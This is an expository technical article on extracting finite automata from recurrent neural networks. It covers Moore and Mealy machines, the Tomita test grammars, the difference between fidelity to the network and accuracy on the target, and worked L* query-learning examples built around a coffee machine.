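# Extracting finite automata from recurrent neural networks by query learning: Moore machines, Mealy machines and how faithful they are

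## What are recurrent networks and finite automata, and why extract one from the other?

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one symbol at a time. After each symbol it updates its hidden state, a vector of numbers that holds all the information it keeps about what it has read. A finite automaton also reads one symbol at a time, but it keeps track only of which of finitely many states it is in, so a table or diagram can describe it fully. Extracting an automaton from a network means building one whose outputs match the network's as closely as possible. Jacobsson (2006) writes in *Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* that the result should mimic the network and be easier to understand.

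### Strings, networks and automata

An alphabet $\Sigma$ is a finite set of symbols, such as {0, 1}. A string is a finite sequence of symbols, and $\Sigma^*$ is the set of all strings over $\Sigma$, including the empty string $\varepsilon$, which has no symbols. If a string $w$ consists of $u$ followed by $v$, then $u$ is a prefix of $w$ and $v$ is a suffix. For example, 10 is a prefix of 1011 and 11 is a suffix. A language is any set of strings.

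A recurrent network consists of a start vector $h_0$, an update function $g$ and an output function $f$. On the string $x_1 \dots x_n$ it computes

$$h_t = g(h_{t-1}, x_t) \quad \text{for } t = 1, \dots, n,$$

and its output on the string is $f(h_n)$. In the simplest case $f$ returns either "accept" or "reject", and the language of the network is the set of strings it accepts. This is the setting of Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2022), in *Extracting automata from recurrent neural networks using queries and counterexamples (extended version)*, whose notation is close to the one here.

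Architectures differ mainly in $g$. The Elman network, the original form, uses $g(h, x) = \tanh(W_x x + W_h h + b)$, where training sets the matrices $W_x$ and $W_h$ and the vector $b$. Much of the early extraction work used second-order networks, which multiply state and input instead of adding them. Unit $i$ of the new state is $\phi(\sum_{j,k} W_{ijk} h_j x_k)$, where $\phi$ is a squashing function, so each input symbol in effect selects its own transition matrix. A gated recurrent unit (GRU) computes a candidate for the new state and mixes it with the old state. Further trained functions, called gates, set the proportions of the mix for each coordinate.

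A long short-term memory network (LSTM) carries two vectors from step to step, a hidden vector and a memory vector, and the next value of each depends on both. Weiss and colleagues join them into one vector, so an LSTM layer of size 50 has a state of 100 numbers. In a network with several layers, the state is all the layers' vectors joined end to end. From here on, "hidden state" means this whole vector, although for an LSTM many programmers use the term for only the hidden vector.

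A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) has the same parts as a recurrent network, but its states come from a finite set $Q$ instead of being vectors. It has a start state $q_0$, a transition function $\delta$ that gives the next state for each state and symbol, and a set $F$ of accepting states. It accepts a string if reading the string from $q_0$ ends in $F$. A DFA is a Moore machine with two outputs, accept and reject, because its output depends only on the state reached. A Mealy machine attaches its outputs to transitions instead. A language is regular if some DFA accepts exactly the strings in it.

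Many different DFAs accept the same language, and the minimal one is the one with the fewest states. Two states are equivalent if every string $z$ is either accepted from both or rejected from both. A DFA is minimal exactly when the start state can reach every state and no two states are equivalent. Similarly, two strings $u$ and $v$ are equivalent for a language $L$ if, for every $z$, $uz$ is in $L$ exactly when $vz$ is. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, which *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (Marzouk, 2020) takes as a starting point, $L$ is regular if and only if this relation on strings has finitely many classes. The minimal DFA then has one state per class, and it is unique up to the names of its states. Its size therefore depends only on the language, not on how a network stores what it has read.

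### A network is already an automaton, though perhaps an infinite one

Marzouk covers both kinds of machine with one definition, a "sequential machine": a set of states of any sort, a start state, a transition function and an output function. With a finite set of states and two outputs this is a DFA. With vectors of real numbers as states it is a recurrent network. A network therefore needs no conversion to count as a deterministic automaton. What it may lack is finiteness, because each new string can lead to a vector that no earlier string has reached. (On an actual computer the set is finite, but a state of fifty 32-bit numbers has $2^{1600}$ possible settings, so this is no help to anyone who wants to draw a diagram.)

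A DFA can still accept exactly the same language as the network, even if every string leads the network to a different vector. Such a DFA exists exactly when the network's language has finitely many Myhill–Nerode classes. Weiss and colleagues point out that some recurrent architectures can count, so a DFA may be unable to represent what such a network has learned.

A small example is parity, where the task is to output 1 if the string so far contains an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. The DFA has two states, "even" and "odd". It starts in "even", changes state on each 1 and stays in the same state on each 0.

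A network with two hidden units can do the same. Call the units $a$ and $b$, start both at 0, and let

$$a_t = \max(0,\; a_{t-1} + b_{t-1} - x_t), \qquad b_t = \max(0,\; x_t - a_{t-1} - b_{t-1}),$$

with output $a_t + b_t$. On the string 1011 the hidden state runs from (0, 0) through (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 0) to (0, 1), and the output at the end is 1, which is right, as there are three 1s. No string leads to any vector other than these three. Read as an automaton, then, this network has three states, one more than it needs: (0, 1) and (1, 0) both mean "odd", and they differ only in whether the last symbol was a 1 or a 0. They are equivalent in the sense above, and merging them gives back the two-state DFA.

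Trained networks also have this kind of redundancy, and far more of it. In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, van Rossem and Saxe (2025) trained a network of 100 units to compute parity on every string up to length 10, and it then solved the task on strings as long as 10,000. When they took its hidden vectors as states and followed the transitions between them, they got a finite automaton with many more than two states, which a standard minimisation algorithm reduced to the two-state one. Nothing in the training favours the smallest automaton that works. They explain that training tends to merge the hidden states of longer strings that call for the same future outputs, while those of short strings often stay separate.

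### The test languages

Most extraction papers test on the Tomita grammars, seven small regular languages over {0, 1} from 1982. The state counts below are for each language's minimal DFA and include the rejecting state that no input can leave, if there is one.

| No. | Strings in the language | States |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | only 1s (1*) | 2 |
| 2 | 10 repeated any number of times ((10)*) | 3 |
| 3 | no odd-length run of 1s with an odd-length run of 0s anywhere after it | 5 |
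| 4 | no 000 anywhere | 4 |
| 5 | an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s | 4 |
| 6 | number of 0s minus number of 1s is a multiple of 3 | 3 |
| 7 | some 0s, then 1s, then 0s, then 1s, any of these possibly absent (0\*1\*0\*1\*) | 5 |

*An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) describes Grammar 3 as an odd number of consecutive 1s "always followed by" an even number of consecutive 0s, which could mean immediately followed. Under that reading, the string 100110 belongs to the language. Under the definition in the table, which is from Weiss and colleagues, it does not, because it starts with an odd run of 1s (a single 1) and ends with an odd run of 0s (a single 0).

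The seven grammars are all small, but they are not equally hard. Grammar 1 contains exactly one string of each length, so an automaton that rejects everything classifies nearly all random strings correctly. In grammar 5, changing any one symbol of an accepted string turns it into a rejected string. Wang and colleagues needed about 800 passes through the training data before a second-order network classified every test string of grammar 5 correctly, compared with about 40 for grammars 3 and 4.

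These languages are convenient because the correct DFA is known, so an extracted one can be compared with it. They are still in use. For example, *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle, 2025) compares its method with earlier ones on networks trained on the Tomita grammars.

The other usual test is balanced parentheses, which Muškardin (2024), in *Modelling and Analysis of Machine Learning Systems with Automata Learning*, uses alongside the Tomita grammars. In Weiss and colleagues' version, the alphabet is the two parentheses and the letters a to z, and a string belongs to the language if its parentheses match up, as in a(a)ba or (()). The language is not regular because it has infinitely many classes. A string of $m$ opening parentheses and a string of $n$, where $m \neq n$, are in different classes, since adding $m$ closing ones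 completes the first but not the second. If the depth of nesting is limited to $d$, the language becomes regular, and its smallest DFA has $d + 2$ states: one for each number of open parentheses from 0 to $d$, and one for failure. A DFA can therefore recognize balanced parentheses up to any fixed depth, but not the full language.

### What people want from extraction

One reason to extract an automaton is to inspect a network's behaviour as a whole. Da Silva and Yovine (2026) argue in *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors* that explanations of single predictions do little to characterise a model; with an extracted automaton, one can reason about the language the model accepts. Wang and colleagues have in mind fields such as credit scoring and medical diagnosis, where someone must validate a model before it is used.

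An automaton can also be analyzed with existing software engineering tools, such as model checking, which automatically searches for any way a system could violate a stated property. On a DFA, this is a search through a finite graph. Marzouk describes the long-term goal as a compiler that turns a network's weights into a symbolic program that people can debug and model-check. A property proved of the automaton holds for the network only as far as the two agree, so it is important to measure their agreement.

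Extraction can be useful even when it fails. Weiss and colleagues trained an LSTM to recognise simple email addresses until it made no errors on 40,000 training strings or 2,000 test strings. Their extraction ran for 400 seconds without producing an automaton that represented the network, but it quickly found strings that the network misclassified, including 25.net, which the network accepted although it has no @ sign.

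Extraction methods fall into two families, which *A Comparative Study of Rule Extraction for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) calls "compositional" and "pedagogical". Compositional methods record the network's hidden states, group similar ones and treat each group as a state of the automaton. Pedagogical methods run the network on chosen strings and build the automaton from its outputs, typically with Angluin's L* algorithm (1987).

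The first extraction methods grouped hidden states. In 1989 Cleeremans and colleagues found that the hidden states of an Elman network trained on a regular language cluster in a way that resembles a DFA, and in the early 1990s Giles and colleagues turned this into an extraction method for second-order networks. Kolen objected in 1994, in a paper with "Fool's gold" in its title, that nearby hidden states can drift apart exponentially fast, so a group of them may scatter on the same input and look nondeterministic although the network is deterministic. Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, studied the quality of the extracted rules; their algorithm could produce several different automata, which raises the question of which to prefer. In the same year Casey proved that a network which robustly learns a regular language must organise its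 state space to correspond with the target automaton, a result that still motivates work such as *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026). Extraction by querying remained rare, and the survey in Jacobsson's thesis lists only one method that ignored the network's internal state. That changed in 2018, when Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav made the trained network the teacher in L*, using its hidden states only to look for mistakes in the proposed automaton. The approach has since spread beyond finite automata, and da Silva and Yovine apply a method derived from it to nested languages and to transformers.

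### Matching the network or matching the target

Suppose a network trained on a target language $L$ actually accepts the language $L_R$, and the automaton extracted from it accepts $L_A$. The automaton describes the network correctly if $L_A = L_R$, and it describes the rule behind the training data correctly if $L_A = L$. The literature often doesn't distinguish these conditions, which doesn't matter if the network has learned its target perfectly, because then $L_R = L$.

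In their 2018 comparison of architectures, Wang and colleagues measured each extracted DFA's accuracy on test strings labelled with the true grammar, and how often the extracted DFAs were identical to the true DFA. These are reasonable measures of how well a grammar can be recovered through a network, but neither compares the automaton with the network it came from.

In experiments a year earlier, Wang and colleagues trained a network on grammar 4. After 70 passes through the training data, it classified every test string of up to 15 symbols correctly, but it was right on less than 1% of strings of length 200. The DFA they extracted from it had recovered the grammar and classified all of the long strings correctly, so it disagreed with the network on more than 99% of them. Two networks with only nine hidden units also had perfect scores on the short test strings. The DFAs extracted from them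 scored 93% and 98% on the same strings, but on longer strings they eventually made fewer errors than the networks. Wang and colleagues present this as a point in favour of extraction, which it is if the aim is a good classifier for long strings, but it is a failure if the aim is to find out what the network does. For that purpose, an automaton has to reproduce the network's errors, so one extracted from the email network would have to accept 25.net.

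Suppose that, on a fixed distribution of strings, the network is wrong about the target on a share $e$ of strings and the automaton on a share $a$. With only two possible outputs, the network and automaton disagree exactly when one is wrong and the other right, so they disagree on a share between $|a - e|$ and $a + e$. We can therefore infer output fidelity, the share of strings on which they agree, from accuracy against the target only when $e$ is close to zero on the strings in question. The grammar 4 network, for example, had $e = 0$ up to length 15 but $e > 0.99$ at length 200.

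## How do Moore and Mealy machines differ?

A DFA either accepts or rejects each string. Many networks produce an output after every symbol, often with more than two possible values, so an automaton meant to match one needs the same kind of output. A Moore machine has one output for each state, while a Mealy machine has one for each transition. The choice between them affects how many states the automaton needs and which of its outputs to compare with which of the network's.

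### The two definitions

Both types of machine have finitely many states $Q$, a start state $q_0$ and a transition function $\delta$, just as a DFA does. In place of accepting states they have a finite set of outputs $O$ and an output function $\lambda$. They differ only in what $\lambda$ depends on:

$$\lambda: Q \to O \;\text{ (Moore)}, \qquad \lambda: Q \times \Sigma \to O \;\text{ (Mealy)}.$$

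Suppose a machine reads $x_1 \dots x_n$ and passes through the states $q_0, q_1, \dots, q_n$. A Moore machine outputs $\lambda(q_0), \lambda(q_1), \dots, \lambda(q_n)$, and a Mealy machine outputs $\lambda(q_0, x_1), \dots, \lambda(q_{n-1}, x_n)$. So $n$ input symbols give $n + 1$ outputs from a Moore machine and $n$ from a Mealy machine. The extra output is $\lambda(q_0)$, the Moore machine's output on the empty string. *Learning Moore Machines from Input-Output Traces* (Giantamidis and Tripakis, 2016) defines Moore machine traces with these $n + 1$ outputs. A Mealy machine has no output on the empty string because, as Muškardin notes, its start state produces nothing until an input arrives.

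A DFA is a Moore machine with two outputs, but several DFAs running in parallel can represent a Moore machine with more. Giantamidis and Tripakis encode each of the $m$ outputs in $\lceil \log_2 m \rceil$ bits and use one DFA per bit, which lets them apply an existing DFA learner to Moore machines.

The names come from two papers of the 1950s. George Mealy's *A Method for Synthesizing Sequential Circuits* (1955) is about designing circuits with memory, and Edward Moore's "Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines" (1956) is about what an experimenter can learn about a machine from its inputs and outputs. Mealy's paper came out first, but it already has a part on "Moore's Theory". Chang (1963) restates both models in *Automata & Sequential Machines, A Survey*. In Moore's model, the present output depends only on the present state, which depends on the previous state and previous input. In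 Mealy's model, the present state and present input together determine both the present output and the next state. A Mealy circuit with only one state is "combinational", meaning that its output depends only on the current input.

### A coffee machine both ways

Muškardin illustrates the difference with a coffee machine whose inputs are "coin" and "button". Pressing the button produces coffee if the customer has put in a coin since the last coffee. Extra coins make no difference, and without a coin the button produces no coffee.

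The Moore version has three states, one for each output:

| State | Output | Next state on coin | Next state on button |
|---|---|---|---|
| $q_0$ (start) | init | $q_1$ | $q_0$ |
| $q_1$ | beep | $q_1$ | $q_2$ |
| $q_2$ | coffee | $q_1$ | $q_0$ |

The Mealy version needs only two, which we can call "unpaid" and "paid":

| State | On coin | On button |
|---|---|---|
| unpaid (start) | output beep, go to paid | output init, stay in unpaid |
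| paid | output beep, stay in paid | output coffee, go to unpaid |

Here are both machines on the input button, coin, coin, button, button:

| Symbol read | none yet | button | coin | coin | button | button |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moore state reached | $q_0$ | $q_0$ | $q_1$ | $q_1$ | $q_2$ | $q_0$ |
| Moore output | init | init | beep | beep | coffee | init |
| Mealy state reached | unpaid | unpaid | paid | paid | unpaid | unpaid |
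| Mealy output | (none) | init | beep | beep | coffee | init |

The two machines give the same outputs from the first input symbol on. The Moore states $q_0$ and $q_2$ both correspond to the Mealy state "unpaid". From either one, a coin gives a beep, the button gives "init", and all later outputs are the same. The Moore machine has to keep them separate only because one has the output "init" and the other "coffee".

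The coffee machine also shows how the coding into DFAs works. Let init be 00, beep 01 and coffee 10. The DFA for the first bit accepts the input sequences that end with a coffee, and needs three states. The DFA for the second bit accepts the sequences that end with a coin, and needs two. Together they reproduce the Moore machine. But two DFAs learned separately from a few examples may both accept the same sequence, and the resulting code 11 doesn't stand for any output.

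### How many states each type needs

The number of states each type needs depends only on the behaviour it must produce. A Mealy machine's behaviour is a function $F: \Sigma^+ \to O$, where $\Sigma^+$ is the set of nonempty strings and $F(w)$ is the output that comes with the last symbol of $w$.

Every function from nonempty input strings $\Sigma^+$ to outputs $O$ is the behaviour of some Mealy machine if we allow infinitely many states. This is a standard fact in coalgebra, a mathematical theory of state-based systems, and both *Well-Pointed Coalgebras* (2013) and *Bisimilar States in Uncertain Structures* (2023) state it. The second paper also gives an equivalent description of a Mealy behaviour, as a map from input strings to output strings of the same length in which reading more symbols never changes an earlier output. For Moore machines, also allowing infinitely many states, *Towards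 a Uniform Theory of Effectful State Machines* (2014) gives the set of behaviours as all functions from $\Sigma^*$ to $O$. A Moore behaviour is therefore a Mealy behaviour plus one output for the empty string.

Now say that two strings $u$ and $v$ are Mealy-equivalent if

$$F(uz) = F(vz) \quad \text{for every nonempty string } z,$$

and Moore-equivalent if, in addition, $F(u) = F(v)$. Moore equivalence is the Myhill–Nerode relation with outputs in place of membership in a language. Mealy equivalence differs from it only in leaving out the empty continuation.

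The minimal Mealy machine has one state for each class of Mealy-equivalent strings. It starts in the class of $\varepsilon$, and the symbol $a$ leads from the class of $u$ to the class of $ua$, with output $F(ua)$. Any string in the class gives the same result. If $u$ and $v$ are equivalent, then $F(ua) = F(va)$, because $a$ is a nonempty continuation, and $ua$ and $va$ are equivalent, because $az$ is nonempty for every $z$. No Mealy machine for $F$ has fewer states, since two strings that lead to the same state have the same outputs from then on and are therefore equivalent. The machine is finite exactly when there are finitely many classes, a result that *Well-Pointed Coalgebras* attributes to Eilenberg. The same construction with Moore equivalence gives the minimal Moore machine, where the class of $u$ has output $F(u)$.

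A Moore state is therefore a Mealy state together with the output on arrival. If the minimal Mealy machine has $n$ states and there are $m$ outputs, the minimal Moore machine has between $n$ and $nm$ states. It may need one more if the empty string gets an output that occurs nowhere else. For the coffee machine the upper limit is $2 \times 3 = 6$, but only three combinations occur, because a beep always leads to "paid" and the other two outputs always lead to "unpaid".

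The size of the input alphabet also limits the number of Moore states. Every nonempty string ends with one of the Mealy machine's $n|\Sigma|$ transitions, and that transition fixes both the state reached and the last output. The Moore machine therefore has at most $n|\Sigma| + 1$ states, including one for the empty string. Over the alphabet {0, 1} this is $2n + 1$, however many outputs there are.

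The gap is widest when the task is to repeat the last symbol read, over an alphabet of $k$ letters. $F(uz)$ is then the last letter of $z$, whatever $u$ is, so all strings are Mealy-equivalent. A Mealy machine needs only one state, with $\lambda(q, a) = a$, and in Mealy's terms the circuit is combinational. A Moore machine needs $k$ states, one for each letter it may output, or $k + 1$ if the empty string has an output of its own. None of these states holds information that affects later outputs.

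Muškardin writes that people often prefer Mealy machines for automata learning because a smaller machine can be more efficient to learn. The difference in size could be substantial for real devices. Smetsers (2017), in *Grammatical Inference as a Satisfiability Modulo Theories Problem*, used Mealy machines that earlier researchers had learned from bank cards. The one for a Maestro card has 6 states and 10 outputs, so a Moore machine for the same card could have up to 60 states, depending on which combinations of state and output occur.

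Two states of a minimal Moore machine are Mealy-equivalent, and can therefore be merged in a Mealy machine, exactly when each input symbol leads from both to the same state. In the coffee machine's table, for example, the rows for $q_0$ and $q_2$ have the same next states. The minimal DFA for "strings that end in 1" has two states, and both go to the rejecting state on 0 and to the accepting state on 1, so a Mealy machine needs only one state.

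None of the seven Tomita grammars passes this test. In grammar 4, which forbids 000, the states record whether the string ends in no 0s, one 0 or two 0s, or has already failed. A 0 leads to the failed state from both the two-0s state and the failed state itself, but a 1 leads back to the start only from the two-0s state. In the other six grammars, too, every pair of states differs in at least one next state. The same holds for balanced parentheses up to a fixed depth, because a letter from a to z leaves every state unchanged. So the minimal Moore and Mealy machines for the usual test languages have the same number of states, and experiments on these languages can't show a reduction in size from using Mealy machines.

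### Converting one type into the other

To turn a Moore machine into a Mealy machine, keep the states and transitions and move each state's output onto the transitions that enter it:

$$\lambda'(q, a) = \lambda(\delta(q, a)).$$

The new machine gives the same outputs as the old one but omits the first, $\lambda(q_0)$. It may have more states than necessary. For the coffee machine, this step leaves three states, and merging $q_0$ and $q_2$ then gives the two-state version.

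In the other direction, each state of the Moore machine is a pair $(q, o)$ of a Mealy state and the output that came with arriving there. The transitions and outputs are

$$\delta'((q, o), a) = (\delta(q, a),\, \lambda(q, a)), \qquad \lambda'((q, o)) = o.$$

The start state is $(q_0, o_0)$, where $o_0$ is an output for the empty string. It has to be chosen because the Mealy machine doesn't define one. Pairs that no input can reach can be removed. If the Mealy machine was minimal, the remaining pairs form the minimal Moore machine for that choice of $o_0$, because any two pairs differ either in their current output or in a later output for some input.

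With "init" as $o_0$, the two-state coffee machine gives the pairs (unpaid, init), (paid, beep) and (unpaid, coffee), which are $q_0$, $q_1$ and $q_2$. If $o_0$ were instead a new output such as "ready", there would be a fourth state, (unpaid, ready), which the machine would leave at the first input and never re-enter.

Authors often call Moore and Mealy machines equivalent. Chang credits a proof to Cadden, and the lecture page *Moore machines* (2002) credits the conversions between them to Hopcroft and Ullman's 1979 textbook. But "equivalent" can mean two things, depending on how one matches a Moore machine's $n + 1$ outputs to $n$ input symbols.

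One convention drops the Moore machine's initial output and pairs each input $x_t$ with $\lambda(q_t)$, the output of the state just reached. *Moore machines* describes outputs this way, and Smetsers states that the two types are equally expressive if we ignore the Moore machine's initial output. The conversions above follow this convention, under which every Mealy machine has a Moore machine that produces the same outputs.

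The other convention pairs $x_t$ with $\lambda(q_{t-1})$, the output of the state the machine was in when the symbol arrived. Chang seems to have this in mind when he calls Moore's model "input independent" but warns that the outputs depend on the input sequence once it is longer than one symbol. Under this convention, a Moore machine is a Mealy machine whose output function ignores the input, with $\lambda'(q, a) = \lambda(q)$. However, most Mealy machines then have no exact Moore counterpart. For example, a machine that outputs the symbol it has just read has none, because its first output depends on its first input. A Moore machine can at best give the same outputs one step late, which is what Giantamidis and Tripakis mean when they say that delaying the output by one step turns a Mealy machine into a Moore machine.

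For the input sequence button, coin, coin, button, button, the Moore coffee machine's delayed outputs are init, init, beep, beep, coffee. The coffee lines up with the last button press, although the previous press produced it.

A Mealy machine also no longer needs fewer states than a Moore machine if it has to give the Moore machine's outputs one step late. The output that comes with the first symbol after $u$ is then the Moore output of $u$, so two strings have the same future only if their present Moore outputs agree. Mealy equivalence for the delayed outputs is therefore the same as Moore equivalence for the original ones. For example, a Mealy machine for the delayed coffee machine needs three states. One state is also no longer enough for a Mealy machine that repeats its input, because with the delay it has to remember the previous symbol.

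Mixing up the two conventions can ruin a comparison with a network. In the parity task, for example, the output changes whenever the current symbol is 1. If a network computes parity perfectly and someone compares it with the correct two-state Moore machine but delays the machine's outputs by one symbol, the two disagree at every 1. On random strings with equally many 0s and 1s on average, they agree 50% of the time, which is no better than guessing. A network whose output on a string of length $n$ is $f(h_n)$ has the form of a Moore machine, so its output should be compared with that of the state the machine reaches after the last symbol. This form alone doesn't show whether the network's hidden state works more like a Moore state or a Mealy state.

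### Can a Mealy learner learn Moore machines?

Giantamidis and Tripakis argue that a Mealy machine learner can't be used as a black box to learn Moore machines, even though converting between the two types is simple. Their paper is about learning a Moore machine from a fixed set of input-output traces, without asking queries, and reviewers of an early version had suggested that a learner for one type might also work for the other. The two researchers gave two reasons why it wouldn't. The traces have one output too many for a Mealy learner, so they must be transformed first, and the learner returns a Mealy machine, which must then be converted into a Moore machine. They added that the exact transformations and their correctness "remain to be demonstrated", and that this approach might reduce performance.

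A Mealy learner that gets the behaviour exactly right can be used to learn a Moore machine with the constructions above. We remove the first output $y_0$ from every trace, run the learner, and build a Moore machine whose states are the pairs $(q, o)$, with $(q_0, y_0)$ as the start state. If the Mealy machine is correct on every nonempty string, the Moore machine is correct on every string. This supports the claim that a Mealy learner can't be used for Moore machines as it is, but we only have to change the traces it receives and convert the machine it returns.

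The effect on performance is less clear and probably depends on the output convention. If the first output is dropped and the task is to repeat the last of $k$ letters, a Mealy learner has to find one state with $k$ transitions, while a Moore learner has to find at least $k$ states with $k$ transitions each. Going through a Mealy learner therefore seems easier. With delayed outputs, however, a Mealy learner has to find as many states as a Moore learner would, and it also has to discover that the output at each state is the same for all input symbols. If the traces don't cover every symbol at every state, the learned machine may lack this property and so not be a Moore machine.

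Giantamidis and Tripakis found experimentally that learning a more general kind of machine can go wrong. They ran OSTIA, which learns a broader class of machines called subsequential transducers, on traces from Moore machines. It generally failed to learn a Moore machine, even from a "characteristic sample", a set of traces with enough information to reconstruct the machine. Their own algorithm, MooreMI, provably succeeds on such samples. OSTIA's failure is only weak evidence about Mealy learners, because subsequential transducers can output a whole string of symbols on one transition, which gives OSTIA many more ways to go wrong than a Mealy learner would have.

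Smetsers' approach works for both types with little change. His program stores the traces in a tree with one node per input prefix and searches for the smallest machine consistent with the tree. Each node except the root carries the output for its prefix. For a Moore machine, the root also has an output, and each node's output must match the output of the state it maps to. For a Mealy machine, the output at the node for $xa$ must match what the state for $x$ produces on reading $a$. Query learning algorithms need a similarly small change, which is whether they include the empty string among the continuations they test.

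## How does a learner build an automaton from questions and answers?

*Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples* (Angluin, 1987) introduced L*, the algorithm behind most extraction by querying. It involves two programs, a learner and a teacher. The teacher has access to a target, such as a regular language or a trained network, and the learner looks for the minimal automaton with the same behaviour. The learner can ask two kinds of question. In an output query, it sends a string and gets back the target's output. In an equivalence query, it sends a hypothesis automaton, and the teacher either confirms that it agrees with the target on every string or returns a counterexample.

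Output queries alone can't show that a hypothesis is correct, because any finite number of them leaves infinitely many strings unchecked. As Muškardin points out, a hypothesis can be right on every string of length $n$ and wrong on one of length $n + 1$. Angluin (1988) studied several other kinds of query in *Queries and Concept Learning*, but L* needs only output and equivalence queries.

### The observation table

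The learner stores the answers to its output queries in an observation table. Each row corresponds to a prefix $u$ and each column to a suffix $e$ from a set $E$, and their cell holds $F(ue)$, the target's output on $u$ followed by $e$. The rows for a set $S$ of prefixes supply the states of the hypothesis. The other rows are for extensions $ua$, where $u$ is in $S$ and $a$ is a single symbol, and they supply the transitions.

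A row gives only partial information about a string's Myhill–Nerode class, because it covers only the finitely many continuations in $E$. Strings with different rows are not equivalent, but strings with the same row may still differ on a continuation outside $E$. L* treats strings with the same row as equivalent until it finds evidence that they are not.

Before the learner can read off a hypothesis, the table must have two properties:

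- It is closed if every extension has the same row as some prefix in $S$. Otherwise some transition would lead to a state that doesn't exist yet, and the learner moves the offending extension into $S$.
- It is consistent if, whenever two prefixes $u$ and $v$ in $S$ have the same row, $ua$ and $va$ also have the same row for every symbol $a$. Otherwise one state would have two different transitions on $a$. If $ua$ and $va$ differ in column $e$, the learner adds the suffix $ae$, which gives $u$ and $v$ different rows.

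The hypothesis has one state for each distinct row of $S$. It starts in the row of $\varepsilon$, and on the symbol $a$ it goes from the row of $u$ to the row of $ua$. The University of Oxford's *DFA learning* simplifies this by requiring each prefix in $S$ to have a different row, which prevents inconsistencies.

The outputs determine which suffixes $E$ must contain from the start. In a Moore machine, the output of the state for $u$ is $F(u)$, which is in the column for $\varepsilon$, so $E$ starts as $\{\varepsilon\}$. *Guarded Kleene Algebra with Tests* (2022) presents L* in this form for any finite set of outputs, and a DFA is the case with two outputs. In a Mealy machine, the output on reading $a$ in the state for $u$ is $F(ua)$, which is in the column for $a$, so $E$ starts as the set of single input symbols. A Mealy machine produces no output on the empty suffix, so *Output-decomposed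 Learning of Mealy Machines* (2024) allows only nonempty suffixes. In *Inferring Mealy Machines*, Shahbaz and Groz (2009) reduced the worst-case complexity of an earlier extension of L* to Mealy machines and confirmed the gain on a large set of machines.

### The coffee machine as a Mealy machine

To learn the coffee machine of the previous section as a Mealy machine, the learner starts with $S = \{\varepsilon\}$ and $E = \{\text{coin}, \text{button}\}$, and six output queries fill the first table:

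| Group | Prefix | coin | button |
|---|---|---|---|
| $S$ | $\varepsilon$ | beep | init |
| extension | coin | beep | coffee |
| extension | button | beep | init |

This table isn't closed, because no prefix in $S$ has the row (beep, coffee). The learner moves "coin" into $S$ and asks four more queries for its two extensions:

| Group | Prefix | coin | button |
|---|---|---|---|
| $S$ | $\varepsilon$ | beep | init |
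| $S$ | coin | beep | coffee |
| extension | button | beep | init |
| extension | coin, coin | beep | coffee |
| extension | coin, button | beep | init |

Now every extension has a matching row in $S$. The two distinct rows are the states "unpaid" and "paid". The row for "coin, button", for example, equals the row for $\varepsilon$, so the button leads from "paid" back to "unpaid", with output coffee. This is the two-state machine from the previous section, and the first equivalence query confirms it.

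### The coffee machine as a Moore machine

With $E = \{\varepsilon\}$, each row is a single output. The first three queries give "init" for $\varepsilon$, "beep" for "coin" and "init" for "button". The learner moves "coin" into $S$, finds that its extension "coin, button" has the new output "coffee", and moves that into $S$ too. Then the table is closed:

| Group | Prefix | $\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|
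| $S$ | $\varepsilon$ | init |
| $S$ | coin | beep |
| $S$ | coin, button | coffee |
| extension | button | init |
| extension | coin, coin | beep |
| extension | coin, button, coin | beep |
| extension | coin, button, button | init |

The three rows of $S$ are the states $q_0$, $q_1$ and $q_2$, and the first hypothesis is again correct. The run took seven output queries, three fewer than the Mealy run, although the resulting machine is larger. One column was enough to tell the states apart because each state of this machine happens to have a different output.

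### The coffee machine as a DFA

Suppose now that the teacher reveals only whether the last output was coffee. The target is then the language of input sequences that end in a coffee, and its minimal DFA has three states. With 1 for accept and 0 for reject, the first table contains only zeros:

| Group | Prefix | $\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|
| $S$ | $\varepsilon$ | 0 |
| extension | coin | 0 |
| extension | button | 0 |

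The table is closed and consistent, so the learner proposes a one-state DFA that rejects everything. The teacher returns the counterexample "coin, button".

In Angluin's version of L*, the learner adds the counterexample and all its prefixes to $S$, which here means "coin" and "coin, button". The table is still closed, but it is no longer consistent. The prefixes $\varepsilon$ and "coin" both have the row 0, yet "button" has 0 and "coin, button" has 1. The learner therefore adds the suffix "button", and the table becomes

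| Group | Prefix | $\varepsilon$ | button |
|---|---|---|---|
| $S$ | $\varepsilon$ | 0 | 0 |
| $S$ | coin | 0 | 1 |
| $S$ | coin, button | 1 | 0 |
| extension | button | 0 | 0 |
| extension | coin, coin | 0 | 1 |
| extension | coin, button, coin | 0 | 1 |
| extension | coin, button, button | 0 | 0 |

The table has three distinct rows, and the hypothesis is the minimal DFA. The learner used 11 output queries and two equivalence queries. It needed the second column because the states for $\varepsilon$ and "coin" have the same output and differ only in what happens after the button.

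A Mealy learner's first hypothesis can be wrong in the same way. Muškardin runs L* on another coffee machine, which gives coffee only if the number of coins since the last button press is even and above zero. Neither the start state nor the state after one coin gives coffee at the next press, so all rows of the first table are equal and the first hypothesis has one state. The counterexample, four coins and then the button, leads to the suffix "coin, button", which lets the learner find all three states.

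D'Souza (2020), in *Model Learning*, gives a longer run for Tomita grammar 5 (an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s), written there with the letters a and b. The first hypothesis has two states, one accepting and one rejecting. The counterexample 11 leads to the suffix 0 and a hypothesis with three states, which doesn't yet distinguish "only the number of 1s is odd" from "both numbers are odd". The counterexample 011 then leads to the suffix 1 and the correct DFA with four states.

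### Using only one suffix of the counterexample

Adding every prefix of a long counterexample is wasteful. If the teacher had answered the one-state hypothesis with "coin, coin, coin, button", Angluin's learner would have added four prefixes to $S$, three of which belong to the same state, and the final table would have had 11 rows instead of seven.

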